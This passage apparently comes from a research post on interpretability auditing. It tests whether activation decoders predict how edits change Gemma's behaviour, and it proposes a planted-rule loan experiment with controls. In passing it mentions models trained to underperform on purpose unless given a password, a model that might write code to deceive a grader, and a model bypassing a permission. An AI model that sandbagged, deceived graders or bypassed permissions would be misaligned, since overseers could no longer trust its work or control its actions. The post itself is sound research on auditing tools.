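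The NLA's output almost always mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behavior, but the descriptions that the agent read stated the causal link for only three of 479 true claims (0.6%). Decoding every token of the transcript raised the rate to only 1.2%. Less explicit clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the agent's estimate from the transcript improved the AUROC by just 0.001.

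In one example, a user asked about the goals that people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of a different tool. When the researchers changed that default, Gemma stopped choosing "xqc", so it had been copying the setting. The NLA descriptions at that name mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one. From these descriptions, the agent wrongly concluded that Gemma had chosen a celebrity, and it predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

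The NLA helped in other cases. In one, Gemma recommended a model that cannot generate text as the basis for a chatbot, and the agent had to predict whether reminding Gemma that chatbots must write replies would change this. The NLA descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished between models that can and cannot generate text, and the agent correctly predicted that the reminder would not work. Overall, though, the NLA mainly made the agent more likely to predict no effect. This lowered its accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised it on false ones from 74% to 81%.

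Decoders may have done better on models with planted secrets because a secret word stands out when it is not in the prompt. The cause of a natural behavior is usually already in the prompt, so an auditor needs to know which of the prompt's many features mattered.

The result matters mainly as a guide to cases where the edit cannot be tried, since anyone who can run the model could check its effect directly. The tools could only read activations, and some effects may be unpredictable without running the experiment. In a shorter account, Karvonen and colleagues add that most of the behaviors were simple mistakes or odd choices. A model that writes code to deceive a grader may represent its reasons more clearly.

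They also note that auditors often make claims about a model's beliefs, such as that it viewed bypassing a permission as legitimate. That claim is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permission had it viewed doing so as illegitimate, which is a counterfactual claim. They recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive evidence only, and stating which parts of an explanation were already visible in the transcript.

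Models can learn to predict how edits change their own behavior without a decoder. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on about 24,000 claims about themselves, and trained each on the same number of claims about the other. Both kinds of training brought the models close to Opus 4.8, but neither model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did. Qwen's clear advantage in predicting itself in the earlier test with removed hints may therefore not reflect a general ability.

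### An experiment with a planted rule

A more decisive test would be to plant a rule that a model follows but cannot state, then try to decode it. No published study appears to have done this. Shenoy and colleagues planted many behaviors, and 28 of their models underperform on purpose. Some of these answer maths questions correctly only when given a password. But the researchers trained an adapter to make the models report their behavior and did not decode the models' activations. Taboo models also have planted secrets, but each is a single word that the model can state. In ArticulateRules, models failed to state rules that they followed, but nobody decoded their activations.

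The experiment could use loan decisions and run as follows:

1. Fine-tune several copies of a model on decisions alone, with a different rule for each group of copies. One rule might be to approve applicants who have spent more years in their job than they have children. The rule should be hard to guess from common sense, and its wording should never appear in the training data.
2. Check that each copy follows its rule on new applications. These should include cases where similar rules, such as approving everyone with a long career, would give a different decision.
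3. Ask each copy to state its rule, first freely and then by choosing from a list. Train the copies on correct reports about other rules and ask again. Use the copies that still fail, but also keep some that succeed, because a decoder that fails on both groups may simply be a poor decoder.
4. Decode the activations of the original fine-tuned copies while they judge new applications, one application at a time. A decoder that received many decisions at once could work out the rule from the examples, as a person could.
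5. Give the decoded statement to a reader that has not seen the rule, and have it predict decisions on held-out applications.

The score would be the reader's improvement over its predictions without the decoded statement:

gain = accuracy with the decoded statement − accuracy without it

Testing a stated rule requires held-out applications on which similar rules disagree. If 90% of applicants with long careers also have more years in their job than children, a reader could predict most decisions from the wrong rule, but would need the right rule to predict the other 10%.

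Several controls are needed to show where a successful statement came from.

| Control | What it would show |
|---|---|
| A reader with the applications but no activations | How much of the rule is guessable from the text |
| A reader with the applications and the model's decisions | Whether decoding beats working out the rule from behavior |
| Activations from a copy with a different rule, on the same applications | Whether the decoder responds to the rule or only to the text |
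| A probe trained to tell the rules apart, tested on new copies | Whether the activations contain information about the rule |
| A direct question to the model | Whether the model could have stated the rule without a decoder |

The probe should be tested on copies that were not used to train it, because fine-tuning may leave traces that identify a copy but are unrelated to its rule. The decoder should not be trained on activations from the planted models. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* warns that such training can make an oracle miss the concept it is supposed to find. The layer and token positions should also be chosen using tests on other rules.

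If the probe identified the rule but the decoder could not state it, the decoder would probably be failing to put the information into words. If both failed, the rule might exist only in the weights, as Sherburn and colleagues suggested for fine-tuned GPT-3.

If the decoder stated the rule after direct questions and training on reports had failed, it would have recovered a rule that the model could not state. Researchers could then change the decoded statement from "more years than children" to "fewer years than children" and steer the model with the difference between the two versions. The model's decisions should reverse for most applicants, and edits taken from copies with other rules should not have the same effect.
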